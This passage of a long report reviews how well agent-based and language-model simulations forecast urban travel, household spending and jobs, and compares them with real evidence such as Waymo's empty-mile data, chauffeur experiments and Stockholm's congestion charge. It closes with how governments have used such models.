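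They corrected the fault in their version of CitySim, which brought trip lengths closer to reality, but its simulated movements were still very different from real ones. CitySim's code is not public, so they rebuilt it from published descriptions, and the original might perform differently. They also switched off AgentSociety's social interactions, so their results provide little evidence about its studies of polarisation or rumours.

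In *CityBehavEx*, the same researchers then built a simulator that relies less on large language models (Santos, Viana and Silva, 2026). It uses established formulas for human movement and small trained models that score how well an activity suits an agent's profile and schedule. They simulated 100,000 agents for 75 days in under an hour on one consumer graphics card, and they report a better match with real movement patterns. The match improved because conventional formulas again decided much of where the agents went.

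### A simulation with 500 million households to draw on

The largest project here models household finance in China, without streets or traffic. In *S²-MAS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team centred on the University of Hong Kong, used survey data to construct 500 million synthetic households, each with 36 attributes such as income, debts and education, and simulated 12 million of them. They trained a small language model to make the decisions by choosing from a fixed list of answers, rather than using a chatbot. The 2.9 million training examples came mostly from surveys.

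They then tested it on 240,458 records from people whose answers were not in its training data. The table compares it with three general-purpose chat models and with a method that gives the most common answer to each question, whatever the household.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' trained model | 74.6% |
| Always the commonest answer | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% |
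| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 63.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62.1% |

The trained model scored 2.8 percentage points higher than the simplest possible method, which none of the chat models beat. On a smaller sample, the trained model got 74.7% and GPT-6 Astra, a stronger chat model, got 69.3%.

Accuracy alone understates the models' performance, because a method that always gives the most common answer never identifies an unusual household. Li and colleagues also calculated an F1 score that gives rare answers the same weight as common ones. The trained model scored 38.4, always giving the most common answer scored 32.2, and the three chat models scored between 35.7 and 38.0. The chat models therefore pick up some differences between people, but they often guess an unusual answer when the common one is right.

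Li and colleagues also measured how much the persona contributed to accuracy. On a sample of 20,000 answers, the trained model was right 74.4% of the time with the correct household description, 71.2% with no description and 69.6% with another household's description. Most of its accuracy came from patterns in how people generally answer each question.

In the main simulation, each of the 12 million households decided whether to borrow for a purchase of 20,000 yuan and, in a separate case, for one of 30,000 yuan. The larger offer raised average spending over the year by 2,887 yuan. All 2,364,307 households whose decision maker was 65 or older turned down both offers. Li and colleagues say this pattern needs checking against real demand before anyone uses the results by age for forecasting. The households chose once and did not affect one another, so this is a microsimulation by the definition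 of Polhill and colleagues.

A second test used a real policy, China's October 2018 increase in the monthly tax-free allowance on wages from 3,500 to 5,000 yuan. Li and colleagues simulated the last four months of that year for 1,060 urban households and compared forecasts of annual spending with the recorded amounts. Their largest model had an average error of 51,312 yuan, 2% smaller than the error from assuming that each household spent the same as before. Its average forecast was 20% too low.

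The models' estimates of the tax cut's effect on spending differed much more. The cut gave the average household about 221 yuan over the period. In response, households spent 904 yuan less in the largest model, 503 yuan more in a smaller one, and 250 yuan more under a standard economic formula. The largest model, which came closest on total spending, gave the least plausible estimate of the reform's effect, which is what a finance ministry would want to know. Most of a household's annual spending has nothing to do with the reform, so a model can predict the total fairly well and still get the response to the policy wrong.

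### The case for the approach

A conventional model can include only the reactions to a new technology that its modeller has thought of. A language model is trained on large amounts of text in which people describe their habits, fears and reasons, so it might produce reactions that the modeller missed, such as a parent sending a child to school alone in a robotaxi.

There is some evidence that language models can simulate how people behave. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025), a survey, describes an epidemic simulation in which language-model agents isolated themselves realistically. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) cites research in which language models predicted the outcomes of economic field experiments, though they had blind spots where gender, ethnicity or social norms were involved.

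The epidemic example is weaker than it seems, because recent language models were trained on a great deal of text about Covid-19. An agent that stays at home during an outbreak may be repeating what people did in 2020, a problem that Larooij and Törnberg (2025) call data leakage in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*. They also warn that language models can behave erratically in situations unlike those in their training data. The dispute is therefore about whether language models can be trusted in new situations, where the approach is most promising and where Larooij and Törnberg expect it to be least reliable.

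### Plausible stories from single runs

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interacted with one another. In 15 of them, the only validation was subjective, such as asking people whether the agents' behaviour was believable. Some researchers asked a language model to judge instead. Roughly half of the studies included an objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg count as progress over older agent-based models. One person classified all the studies, so some of the counts are open to dispute.

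Most of the studies also relied on a single run, partly because of cost, although a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Larooij and Törnberg consider a run in which 100 agents each have 10 interactions in each of 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls to the language model. In June 2025 this cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with a more capable one. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two parameters, with ten repeats, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000 or $100,000. Larooij and Törnberg give the second figure as half a million dollars, which does not follow from their own prices. The calibration methods described earlier can need many more runs.

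### Too little variety

Language models tend to make simulated people too similar and too well behaved. Lämmer and colleagues found that agents at every income level cycled a lot, lived healthily and seldom went out at night, which they call a "role model paradox". Their retired agents often cycled where real retired people walked or took the bus. The survey of urban agents also cites a study of simulated votes on urban projects in which the agents did not show a diverse, unbiased range of views.

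A language model can get a population's average preference right but the variation between people wrong. Suppose the most that residents would pay for a robotaxi ride averages €4, and the fare is €5. If the amounts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of €2, about 31% of residents will ride. If a language model gives the right average but a standard deviation of only €0.50, the simulation will predict about 2%. Variation also matters for behaviour that spreads from person to person. In Epstein's model of rebellion, the cautious citizens joined only because a bold one had gone first.

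More detailed personas do not necessarily solve this. Larooij and Törnberg cite research showing that language models often exaggerate stereotypes when asked to speak as a member of a group. A simulated 80-year-old who refuses to use a phone app could be one of these stereotypes, and a planner who took the refusal as evidence might conclude that the city needs no app for older passengers.

### Sensitivity to wording

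Small changes in how researchers set up a simulation can affect the results more than the policy they are studying. When Lämmer and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 with Qwen2.5, another small language model, the typical error in transport shares rose from about 4 to 12 percentage points. Removing the reasoning from the examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

Li and colleagues found a larger difference when they translated the text. In a smaller set of scenarios, raising both the planned purchase and the credit limit by 50% increased average spending by 17,148 yuan when the scenarios were in English, but by only 1,194 yuan when they were in Chinese. The households, loans and trained model were the same in both languages. The simulation of 12 million Chinese households ran in English.

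A conventional model can also be sensitive to its settings, but its parameters have names and ranges, so a modeller can vary them systematically. The wording of a prompt has no obvious range, but researchers can still rerun a simulation with several phrasings, languages and language models to check whether its conclusion holds. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls in its title for such checks before researchers draw scientific claims from these simulations.

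### Answers remembered from training

A language model's training data may include the outcome of a past event, which makes a test on that event too easy. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes a check in which researchers asked language models six questions about events from 2023 onwards. GPT-3.5 gave details of the outcome in four cases, although its training data supposedly ended before the events, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in all six.

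The same paper also tests whether simulated reactions reveal who gains or loses from a policy. The researchers had a language model write how an affected group would respond, then inferred from the response whether the policy helped or harmed the group. They were right 62% of the time, the same as always guessing the most common outcome.

Telling a language model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that a model may avoid mentioning later events while its forecasts still benefit from knowing about them. Building personas from older survey data does not solve it either. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) built American personas from survey waves at least 12 months older than the simulated month, which keeps that month's answers out of the personas but not out of the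 language model's training data.

### A test on something the model has not read about

A fairer test would use a change that happens after the training data end. Suppose a language model's data end in March, and in September a city halves its bus fares or gets its first robotaxis. Before September, researchers would give the agents the public announcement, run the simulation several times and publish the predicted change in trips. Afterward, they would compare that prediction with the actual passenger counts and with two simpler predictions, one from a utility rule and one that assumes no change.

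If the agents did better than both in several cities, planners would have a good reason to use them for new technologies. If the agents did well only on changes from before March, the language model's training data probably included reports of the results.

Nobody appears to have published a test of a simulated city against events later than its language model's training data. The nearest result is in *TEMPO* (2026), which concerns forecasting with language models and does not simulate residents. It tested two models on questions whose answers became public only after February 2026, later than either model's training data. The models were right 48–50% of the time on share prices and 45–55% on salaries, about what guessing would achieve. They were right 65–71% of the time on legal cases, and the researchers suggest that precedents and procedures from before the cut-off helped.

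Travel may lie somewhere between these cases. Many cities have changed their bus fares, and a language model's training data probably includes the results, so the model might predict the effect of another fare cut reasonably well. The first robotaxi service in a region has far fewer precedents.

Until someone runs the test, planners can use language-model agents to suggest reactions that a survey or a conventional model could then examine. For example, if several agents said they would not let a child ride alone, a council could add a question about this to its next travel survey. Larooij and Törnberg also think the agents may be most productive at this early, exploratory stage. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) reports that officials in emergency preparedness may find a simulation useful without relying on its numbers.

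## Comparing simulations with what happened

Researchers simulated fleets of self-driving cars years before any city had one. California has had a commercial robotaxi service since August 2023, and the state requires operators to report how far their cars drive with and without passengers. Researchers can use these reports to check what the simulations assumed about driving without passengers, which strongly affects how much traffic a simulated fleet creates.

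### Empty miles in California

Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, analysed reports up to December 2025 from Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet. Operators keep many details confidential, but the monthly totals are public. They cover 13.8 million trips and 86.3 million vehicle-miles, split into miles driven while waiting for a request, on the way to a confirmed pickup, and with a passenger. Abdelhalim counted the first two categories as empty miles.

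Waymo's cars carried a passenger for about 54% of their miles. The share rose from 36% in the first month as the service grew, then stayed between 55% and 57% from mid-2025 to the end of that year.

When 54% of miles carry a passenger, each passenger mile takes 1 ÷ 0.54 = 1.85 vehicle-miles. If a model assumes 10% empty running, the figure is only 1 ÷ 0.90 = 1.11. The same trips would therefore cause about 67% more driving than the model projects. Fagnant and Kockelman's simulation is an example of the lower figure, with shared cars increasing the distance driven by 11%.

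A difference this large can reverse a study's conclusion. The next table shows how total driving (excluding buses) changes at each level of empty running in the invented town from earlier, where 700 people drive alone and 300 take the bus.

| Who switches to robotaxis | People per occupied vehicle | 10% of distance empty | 46% of distance empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 700 drivers | 1 | +11% | +85% |
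| All 700 drivers | 1.5 | −26% | +23% |
| All 700 drivers and 200 bus passengers | 1 | +43% | +138% |
| All 700 drivers and 200 bus passengers | 1.5 | −5% | +59% |

If robotaxis drive 10% of their miles empty, moderate pooling is enough to reduce traffic. At 46%, each occupied robotaxi would have to carry an average of 1.85 people who used to drive alone to keep traffic from increasing. Waymo's trips averaged about 1.4 passengers, and that figure includes couples and families who would have shared a car anyway.

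This comparison is somewhat unfair because most of the simulations represented large fleets serving much of a city, while an early service has few cars and few customers, so the next passenger is usually farther away. Abdelhalim's figures are consistent with this explanation. Empty miles per trip fell from 5.1 in August 2023 to about 2.8 at the end of 2025, and the average wait between trips fell to about 18 minutes. Waymo told Streetsblog NYC, a transport news site, that its empty running is "decreasing over time".

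However, growth alone does not seem to solve the problem. Miles driven to pickups declined steadily, but miles driven between trips showed no trend. In Streetsblog California's *Why, Robot*, Abdelhalim explains that Waymo sends its cars out from depots, while Uber and Lyft drivers start from homes spread across the area. He adds that a larger fleet means more empty cars, which offsets some of the gains. According to Ars Technica's *Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic*, Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, found that two-thirds of Waymo's empty miles came from cars waiting for a customer.

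Low demand, distant depots and scarce parking could each produce the same share of empty miles, an example of equifinality. The share should fall as the service grows if low demand is the main cause, but it may not if the main cause is depots or parking.

Human ride-hail drivers do little better than Waymo. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that Uber and Lyft cars drive more than 40% of their miles without a fare. In many of the simulations, a central dispatcher kept empty driving well below that level. Waymo also controls its whole fleet but has not yet achieved this.

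The reports also leave out how passengers would have travelled without Waymo, so they show how many miles its cars drove to serve passengers but not whether the cars added to traffic in San Francisco.

### A projection for New York

In 2026, the Sam Schwartz Transportation Research Program at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans used Waymo's California data to project what robotaxis would do in New York. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* reports that Waymo's cars drive 1.71 miles for each mile with a passenger, versus 1.49 for New York's Uber and Lyft cars. A robotaxi would therefore drive 14.8% more to carry the same people. The 1.71 figure means that 42% of Waymo's miles are driven without a passenger, slightly below Abdelhalim's figures for late 2025. The gap may reflect further improvement or a difference in method.

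If the city added 2,000 robotaxis and no other taxi trips disappeared, traffic would grow by 293,800 vehicle-miles a day, according to Streetsblog NYC. If the robotaxis only replaced Uber and Lyft trips, the two ratios imply an increase of about 38,000. The projection varies almost eightfold depending on which trips the robotaxis replace, and the simulations also disagree mainly for this reason.

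The other large assumption is how much the cars park while waiting. Waymo's cars in California spend an estimated 58% of their waiting time parked. The researchers calculated that each percentage-point drop in this share would increase empty miles by 1.5%, so a fleet that parked for only 33% of its waiting time would drive about 37% more empty miles.

The projection could be too high or too low for New York. The city's Uber and Lyft cars drive only about 33% of their miles empty, which suggests that dense demand shortens the trip to the next customer. Robotaxis might benefit in the same way, but they would also struggle to find parking.

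Open Plans, which shares a parent company with Streetsblog, campaigns to reduce driving, and Waymo has a commercial interest in the debate. A Waymo spokesman objected that robotaxis would not replace New York's whole fleet, since the company has about 3,500 vehicles nationwide and the city has more than 100,000 for-hire drivers. That is a reasonable objection to the full-replacement scenario, but it does not affect the estimate for 2,000 cars. Nobody can check the projection yet. Waymo's permit to test in the city with a safety driver expired in March 2026, according to Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*

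### Why pooled taxis did not cut traffic

Ride-hailing has a longer record. In a 2014 study from MIT's Senseable City Lab, Santi and colleagues projected that pooling could cut New York's taxi mileage by 40%. Uber and Lyft then grew rapidly, and both offered pooled rides.

Researchers who measured the effects of ride-hailing in San Francisco found more traffic. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority attributed half of the growth in the city's congestion between 2010 and 2016 to ride-hailing, according to the local news site Mission Local. Ars Technica cites a 2018 finding that ride-hailing caused almost half of the increase in vehicle-miles there. Both shares depend on an estimate of what traffic would have been without ride-hailing, so they are less certain than a count of cars.

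Schaller Consulting found in 2018 that ride-hailing had increased the distance people travelled by car in New York. According to a newspaper article quoted in Slashdot's *Uber Was Supposed to Help Traffic. It Didn't*, Uber Pool, the company's shared service, added 2.6 miles of driving for every mile of private driving it removed, a net increase of 1.6 miles. Many of the passengers would otherwise have used another form of transport, such as the subway.

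The assumption that the number of taxi trips would stay fixed proved wrong. If pooling cuts mileage per trip by 40%, total mileage still increases once the number of trips grows by more than two-thirds, because 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67. Cheaper rides made such growth more likely.

People's reluctance to share rides cannot fully explain the result, because even Uber Pool, which was designed for sharing, added mileage. A simulation that accounted for this reluctance but kept the number of trips fixed would still have left out the extra passengers.

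The lab's later work kept the same assumption. Dezeen's *Algorithms could reduce taxi numbers by half, says Carlo Ratti* quotes Santi on finding the best way to serve the roughly 500,000 taxi trips New Yorkers already made each day. Streetsblog USA's *No, Giant Shared Ubers Aren't About to Solve City Traffic Problems* (2017) describes another MIT study, which found that shared vehicles carrying up to ten people could replace 85% of the city's taxis. The economist Joe Cortright accepted the study's mathematics but rejected its assumptions, so critics had identified the weakness before the evidence from San Francisco came out.

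A second assumption failed. In the calculations, one dispatcher matched all trips, but in reality several companies competed for passengers. According to a City of New York report, ride-hailing companies saturated the market with vehicles to keep waits short, and drivers had no passengers for over 40% of their working time. This added tens of thousands of vehicle-hours a day in Manhattan south of 96th Street. Carlo Ratti, who directs the MIT lab, told MIT News in 2022 that the lack of coordination between companies creates "a huge amount of additional traffic".

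Ratti publicly revised his view in September 2023, in a San Francisco Chronicle article he wrote with John Rossant, the founder of the data-sharing platform CoMotion. They called the lab's research "technically right" but said that it had not taken changes in human behaviour into account, and warned that robotaxis could repeat the mistake on a larger scale. Ars Technica later wrote that two of the 2014 study's authors had walked back their conclusions, but Rossant was not an author of that study.

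What the 40% figure referred to also changed over time. The 2014 study concerned mileage, but Ratti and Rossant describe a taxi fleet 40% smaller, and Mission Local describes 40% of taxis as redundant. The Lisbon simulations showed that mileage and fleet size are not interchangeable.

### Giving households a chauffeur

Because the fixed-trip assumption had failed, modellers needed to know how people would change their travel. Harb and colleagues paid chauffeurs to drive participants' own cars instead of surveying them, so that participants could travel without driving and send the car out without them.

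In *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles* (2018), Harb, Xiao and colleagues describe a pilot with 13 households in the San Francisco Bay Area. They tracked each household's travel for three weeks and provided 60 hours of chauffeur service in the middle week, using the other two weeks for comparison. Participants still paid for fuel and parking, so the experiment changed the effort of driving but not its running cost.

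In *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022) repeated the design with 43 households around Sacramento. Most had a chauffeur for one week, and nine had one for two weeks. The researchers tracked every household vehicle and nearly all the adults, and used a week of travel records from a 2018 survey for comparison.

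| | Bay Area, 2017 | Sacramento, 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 13 | 43 |
| Distance driven | +83% | +60% |
| Share of the extra distance with only the chauffeur in the car | 21% | 47.5% |
| Trips longer than 20 miles | +91% | +75% |
| Trips after 6 pm | +88% | +20% |

Most of the empty miles in the Sacramento study came from picking people up and sending the car home, sometimes to avoid paying for parking. The study's summary attributes over half of the extra distance to empty trips, but the detailed results give 47.5%. The share exceeds half only if it includes trips on which the chauffeur drove friends or children without an adult from the household.

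Driving rose by 33% even excluding the empty trips. Ride-hailing trips fell by 55%. Public transport trips fell by 70%, but from a low starting point, because participants had used public transport for only about 2% of their trips.

Some of the extra driving was clearly valuable to participants. Driving rose by 121% in households with retired people, and older and disabled participants reported that they could travel at night or go farther than before. One retired woman in the pilot had told the researchers that she seldom left her neighbourhood, but she then more than tripled her car travel. She attributed this partly to the novelty of having a chauffeur and partly to trips she had long wanted to make.

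The samples were small and unusual. Harb and colleagues invited 862 households to the Sacramento study and recruited 50, of which seven dropped out when the Covid-19 pandemic began. All the households owned a car, and 88% of participants had a university degree, compared with 29% of people in the region.

The design could also have biased the results in either direction. Novelty probably increased travel, while the 60-hour limit reduced it. Some people in the pilot felt guilty about sending a chauffeur to collect their laundry and might not feel guilty about sending a machine. No one could move to a more distant suburb within a week. On the other hand, 43 households are too few to create traffic jams. If a whole region drove 60% more, traffic would slow down and people would give up some of the extra trips.

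Modellers can therefore best use the experiment as evidence about individual behaviour, building it into a simulation that works out the congestion. Harb and colleagues report that earlier simulations of private self-driving cars projected much smaller increases. A Seattle study projected 4% to 20%, depending on the scenario, and one by the consultancy Fehr & Peers projected up to 35% if every car were self-driving. The modellers had to assume how travellers would respond, and the chauffeur results suggest that some of them assumed too little change. The results are less informative about robotaxis, because passengers pay by the trip and cannot send the car on an errand free of charge.

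### Jobs and the early evidence on AI

The models of automation and jobs are harder to check, partly because the changes they describe take decades. The network model by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, in which automation temporarily raises unemployment, also relied on older estimates of which jobs machines could do. Even perfect data from the past four years would therefore be a weak test of it.

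Employment data from 2026 are mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, of Stanford, reported in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though the title of their paper begins *No Widespread Displacement*. In October, the Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.

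Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November article by Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, and a fall in exposed jobs alone is weak evidence that AI was the cause. Suppose hiring of young people fell by 15% in exposed jobs and 10% in other jobs. A weak economy might explain a 10% fall in both groups, which would leave at most 5 percentage points for AI.

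None of these findings shows the broad loss of employment that Aparicio and colleagues built into their equations. That model gives no dates for the loss, however, so its builders could say it is still to come, which makes the model very hard to prove wrong.

The Stanford and French results also point to a gap in the network model. Its workers have no age, and every unemployed worker already belongs to an occupation. Since vacancies go to applicants at random, a beginner has the same chance as someone with 20 years of experience. The model therefore cannot reproduce a pattern in which employers respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners while keeping their existing staff. A natural next step would be to add age and experience, which would let researchers calibrate the model against hiring data like those from France.

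None of the three studies tests the network model's most distinctive result, that workers in apparently safe jobs can suffer because displaced people compete with them. Researchers could test it by comparing long-term unemployment among electricians or childcare workers with the model's projections, but only in places where AI has already displaced many workers in related occupations.

### A forecast that worked: charging drivers in Stockholm

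Transport models have sometimes forecast the effect of a new policy well. Stockholm tried out a charge on drivers in 2006 and, after a referendum, made it permanent in 2007. *Accuracy of congestion pricing forecasts* (Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues, 2013) compared the planners' forecasts with what happened.

The model correctly indicated the main effects that planners had worried about, including how much traffic would fall at bottlenecks, how many more people would use public transport and whether drivers would crowd onto the ring roads. *The Stockholm Congestion-Charging Trial 2006*, an online summary of the evaluation, puts the measured cut in traffic at about 22%. The charge removed roughly 92,000 car trips, about half of which shifted to public transport. Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues (2012), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, found that the charge's effect had grown slightly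 by mid-2011, after allowing for outside factors.

The forecast's one large error was failing to predict how much queuing times would fall. The model was static, so it spread average traffic over the road network and did not follow queues as they grew and cleared. Eliasson and colleagues concluded that it was still useful and had done considerably better than experts relying on their own judgement.

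The Stockholm model's success supports transport modelling in general more than agent-based modelling, because the model was conventional. A simulation such as MATSim, which represents queues directly, might have predicted queuing times better, but the Stockholm comparison did not test that.

Forecasting the effects of a congestion charge is much easier than forecasting the effects of robotaxis. The planners knew the price, hours and location before the scheme began. The charge made a familiar kind of trip more expensive, and drivers had long been used to weighing money against time. Cars, roads and buses worked much as before. The city could then count vehicles within months and compare the result with the forecast. Someone forecasting robotaxis has to guess the fare, the fleet size, how companies will compete and how people will feel about a kind of travel they have never tried.

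Experience from one city can also improve the forecast for the next. West, Börjesson and Engelson (2016) explain that before Gothenburg introduced its own congestion charge in 2013, its modellers adjusted their estimates of how much drivers would pay to save time, partly because of what had happened in Stockholm. West and colleagues found that the forecast reductions in traffic and travel time were close to the measured ones at peak hours, but that traffic outside the peak fell by more than the model had predicted.

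Even the effect of a road charge can be hard to establish. New York began charging most drivers $9 to enter the busiest part of Manhattan at peak times in January 2025. *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026), from the MTA, the city's public transport authority, found 11% fewer vehicle entries from January to October than there would have been without the charge. The authority estimated that baseline by adjusting traffic counts from October 2022 and 2023 for the time of year.

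The estimates of speed differ more. The authority reports that traffic in the zone and on the highways beside it moved 4.6% faster than a year earlier. In the Transportation Research Board's *New York City Congestion Pricing* (2026), Adam Schmidt of the Citizens Budget Commission, a fiscal watchdog, found that taxi and ride-hailing trips entirely within the zone had sped up by about 1%, from 8.45 to 8.50 miles an hour. A predicted increase of 3% would be too low by the first measure and too high by the second.

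New York City's congestion charge was on track to raise $550 million in its first year, about $50 million (10%) more than originally projected, according to 6sqft's *One year of congestion pricing in NYC, 27 million fewer vehicles*.

Robotaxi modellers can now start to apply what they learn in one city to the next, as Gothenburg's modellers did. They could replace an assumed 10% of empty running with California's 43–45% and test how far that share might fall in a denser city or with a larger fleet. They would need to survey passengers to estimate how many would otherwise have driven, taken a bus or stayed at home, because Waymo's mileage reports do not include that information.

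## How governments and residents have used these models

Governments have seldom used agent-based models to make decisions about cities. Malleson and colleagues, who want planners to use them more, wrote in 2022 that the method was still largely confined to universities and that officials rarely applied it to real policy problems.

The low counts by Polhill and colleagues, described earlier, are consistent with this. The share of modelling papers that mentioned agents ranged from 0.16% in water management to 0.87% in interdisciplinary social science. These figures measure how often researchers used the method, so they are only a rough guide to its use in government. Consultancies may build models for ministries without publishing them in journals, and officials may never see the models that researchers publish.

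Polhill and colleagues explain the slow uptake of these models with an idea from Geoffrey Moore's marketing book *Crossing the Chasm*. Early adopters like a new tool because it is radical, while the much larger group that follows wants something that already works and mostly trusts the opinions of its peers. An impressive new simulation may therefore persuade other modellers but not a transport department, which would rather hear from another transport department.

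Officials already have expert advice, databases, consultants' reports, spreadsheets and their own models, and they may be held personally responsible for a bad decision. They therefore give low priority to an unfamiliar model with complicated results.

### Decisions that followed a model

*Computational Modelling of Public Policy* (Gilbert, Ahrweiler and colleagues, 2018) describes several cases in which a government acted on a simulation. The clearest case began with the UK's 2001 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. Defra, the department responsible for farming, had banned farmers from moving livestock off a farm for 20 days after a new animal arrived. The rule caused farmers serious difficulties, and an official inquiry recommended keeping it only until someone had weighed its costs and benefits.

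Defra commissioned that analysis in September 2002 and needed the answer early in 2003, before the spring season for moving animals. It did not routinely collect data on livestock movements at the time. The modellers built a simple model called Silent Spread, with help from a wide range of experts, and added detail in stages. They found that the time taken to detect the disease affected the size of an outbreak much more than the length of the ban did. The government cut the ban to six days, on condition that the livestock industry also made commitments.

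Silent Spread was an aggregate model, but Defra used an agent-based one, Exodis-FMD, to plan how to fight the next outbreak. Its agents are farms, placed on a map of the UK using farm census data, and it simulates how the disease would spread between them under different control strategies. The next table lists these two cases with two others from Gilbert and colleagues and two British projects that Malleson and colleagues describe.

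| Subject | Who wanted the model | What it was for | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on moving livestock (aggregate model) | Defra | Deciding whether to shorten the ban | The government cut it from 20 days to 6 |
| Plans for a foot-and-mouth outbreak | Defra | Comparing culling, vaccination and other controls | Officials used it during the 2007 outbreak and to test later changes |
| Horizon 2020, a research programme of about €77 billion | European Commission | Testing new funding rules, such as more support for small firms | The results informed the programme's design |
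| Licences to take water from rivers in England | UK government | Testing proposed reforms on simulated licence holders | The team found unwelcome side effects and improved the reforms |
| Traffic in Birmingham, Manchester and Newcastle | The Alan Turing Institute, with the UK Department for Transport and others | Testing measures such as low-traffic neighbourhoods | A working prototype |
| Police resources in England and Wales | The Alan Turing Institute, for the police | Testing how forces would cope if crime changed | Still in development in 2022 |

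The first four rows show that a simulation can influence a government, but not how often this happens. Gilbert and colleagues chose the examples from their own experience. One of those colleagues, Helen Wilkinson, worked for Risk Solutions, the consultancy whose reports document the livestock and water models. They are well placed to know what happened in the meetings, but an outsider might judge the models' influence differently. "Informed the design" is also vague and could mean that a result changed a rule or that officials read it and kept the rule they already had.

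None of the four concerns new technology in a city. The two urban projects come closer, but Malleson and colleagues describe only tools and goals, and report no decision based on either project. The mobility project is a prototype digital twin that takes live data from the three cities. To test a low-traffic neighbourhood, it combines past commuting data with current movements to estimate who is travelling where and why. It then uses a detailed traffic simulation to predict how closing or calming certain streets would change those journeys.

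The police model starts with a microsimulation that generates a realistic pattern of crimes for any of the 43 police force areas. An agent-based model then assigns officers to those crimes, following rules the researchers wrote with serving police. A chief constable could use it to ask how long victims would wait if fraud doubled while burglary fell.

The International Transport Forum followed its Lisbon study with simulations of shared fleets in Auckland, Dublin and Helsinki. The effect of such simulations on a city's decisions is much harder to document than the simulations themselves, because ministers may read many reports before a decision and seldom record which one influenced it.

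### How a model can make a decision worse

*Using agent-based simulation to inform policy* (Edmonds and ní Aodha, 2019) uses the collapse of the cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador as a warning. During the 1980s, the Canadian fisheries department's models showed a growing stock, and investment in the fishery continued, although inshore fishermen said repeatedly that the cod were disappearing. In 1989 the department revised its models and found that it had overestimated the number of fish by up to a factor of two. Canada closed the fishery on 2 July 1992, and 30,000 people lost their jobs that day.

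Researchers have also blamed overfishing, environmental conditions and poor management, so the models were at most one cause. The models used equations for the whole stock and did not represent individual fish or boats. Edmonds and ní Aodha still expect agent-based models to pose the same danger to a greater degree, because a simulation that looks like the real world is more persuasive. They list ten ways modelling for policy goes wrong, several of which could easily affect a city planning for robotaxis.

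One mistake is using a model for a purpose its builders did not design or test it for. Agent-based models are particularly prone to this because they are flexible and easy to copy. The Lisbon simulations, for example, estimated how few shared cars could serve a fixed set of trips. A council could not use them to predict how much people would travel, because the researchers had assumed the number of trips. The more assumptions a model contains, the harder it is for a new user to notice that one of them no longer holds. Defra avoided this mistake when it paid for a second foot-and-mouth model instead of using the first for a new purpose.

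Uncertainty can also be lost when modellers report their results to ministers. Edmonds and ní Aodha illustrate this with a simulated sea in which plants and many species of fish evolve and eat one another. They saved one mature ecosystem, then ran it forward 20 times for each level of fishing, changing only the random draws.

The average catch was highest when boats tried to take about 50 fish per time step, but at every level above 30, all the fish died out in at least one of the 20 runs. A minister who saw only the average would choose 50, but might stay well below 30 after seeing every run. The result illustrates the risk of choosing a policy by its average outcome. It does not apply to any actual fishery, and Edmonds and ní Aodha do not claim that it does.

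Many people would leave out the uncertainty without meaning to mislead anyone. A briefing has room for one chart, and students in the workshops about The Hague preferred the chart of averages when they also had one showing the uncertainty. Gilbert and colleagues add that officials often have to fill in an impact assessment form that requires figures. In the water project, producing those figures took up a significant share of the modelling effort, although the team thought the greater benefit came from having to state the reforms precisely in order to program them, and from running many scenarios, which exposed problems in the design.

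Results can also come too late. Gilbert and colleagues say that policy decisions almost always move quickly and that modellers find it hard to predict what officials will need. Departments may also lack a flexible way to buy complex modelling. Silent Spread met its deadline because its builders included only what was essential to one question. Polhill and colleagues suggest keeping several small projects going and expanding whichever one a government suddenly needs, rather than putting everything into one flagship model. For example, a city that learned in March that a robotaxi company wanted to start in June would not have time to build a synthetic population, but it could adapt one that a university already maintained.

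Some failures would remain even if a model were good and arrived on time. A simulation can estimate how much a road charge would cost poorer drivers, but the council must still decide how much weight to give their loss. Edmonds and ní Aodha warn that a technical model can make disputes about such choices look like questions of fact. It can also lead people to disregard evidence that is hard to put into numbers, as happened with the fishermen's reports.

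### Listing what could go wrong

Officials usually want a model to predict the results of several policies so that someone can pick the best. Edmonds and ní Aodha doubt that most agent-based models can do this, and they know of none that has predicted social outcomes reliably. They accept that prediction may be feasible where there are few possible outcomes and a lot of data.

One proposal is to use the models to find ways a policy might go unexpectedly wrong, without estimating how likely each one is. The city can then decide what early signs to look for. If some runs of a robotaxi model ended with a collapse in bus services, for example, the city might watch passenger numbers on its weakest evening routes and agree in advance to protect those routes if numbers fell by a certain amount.

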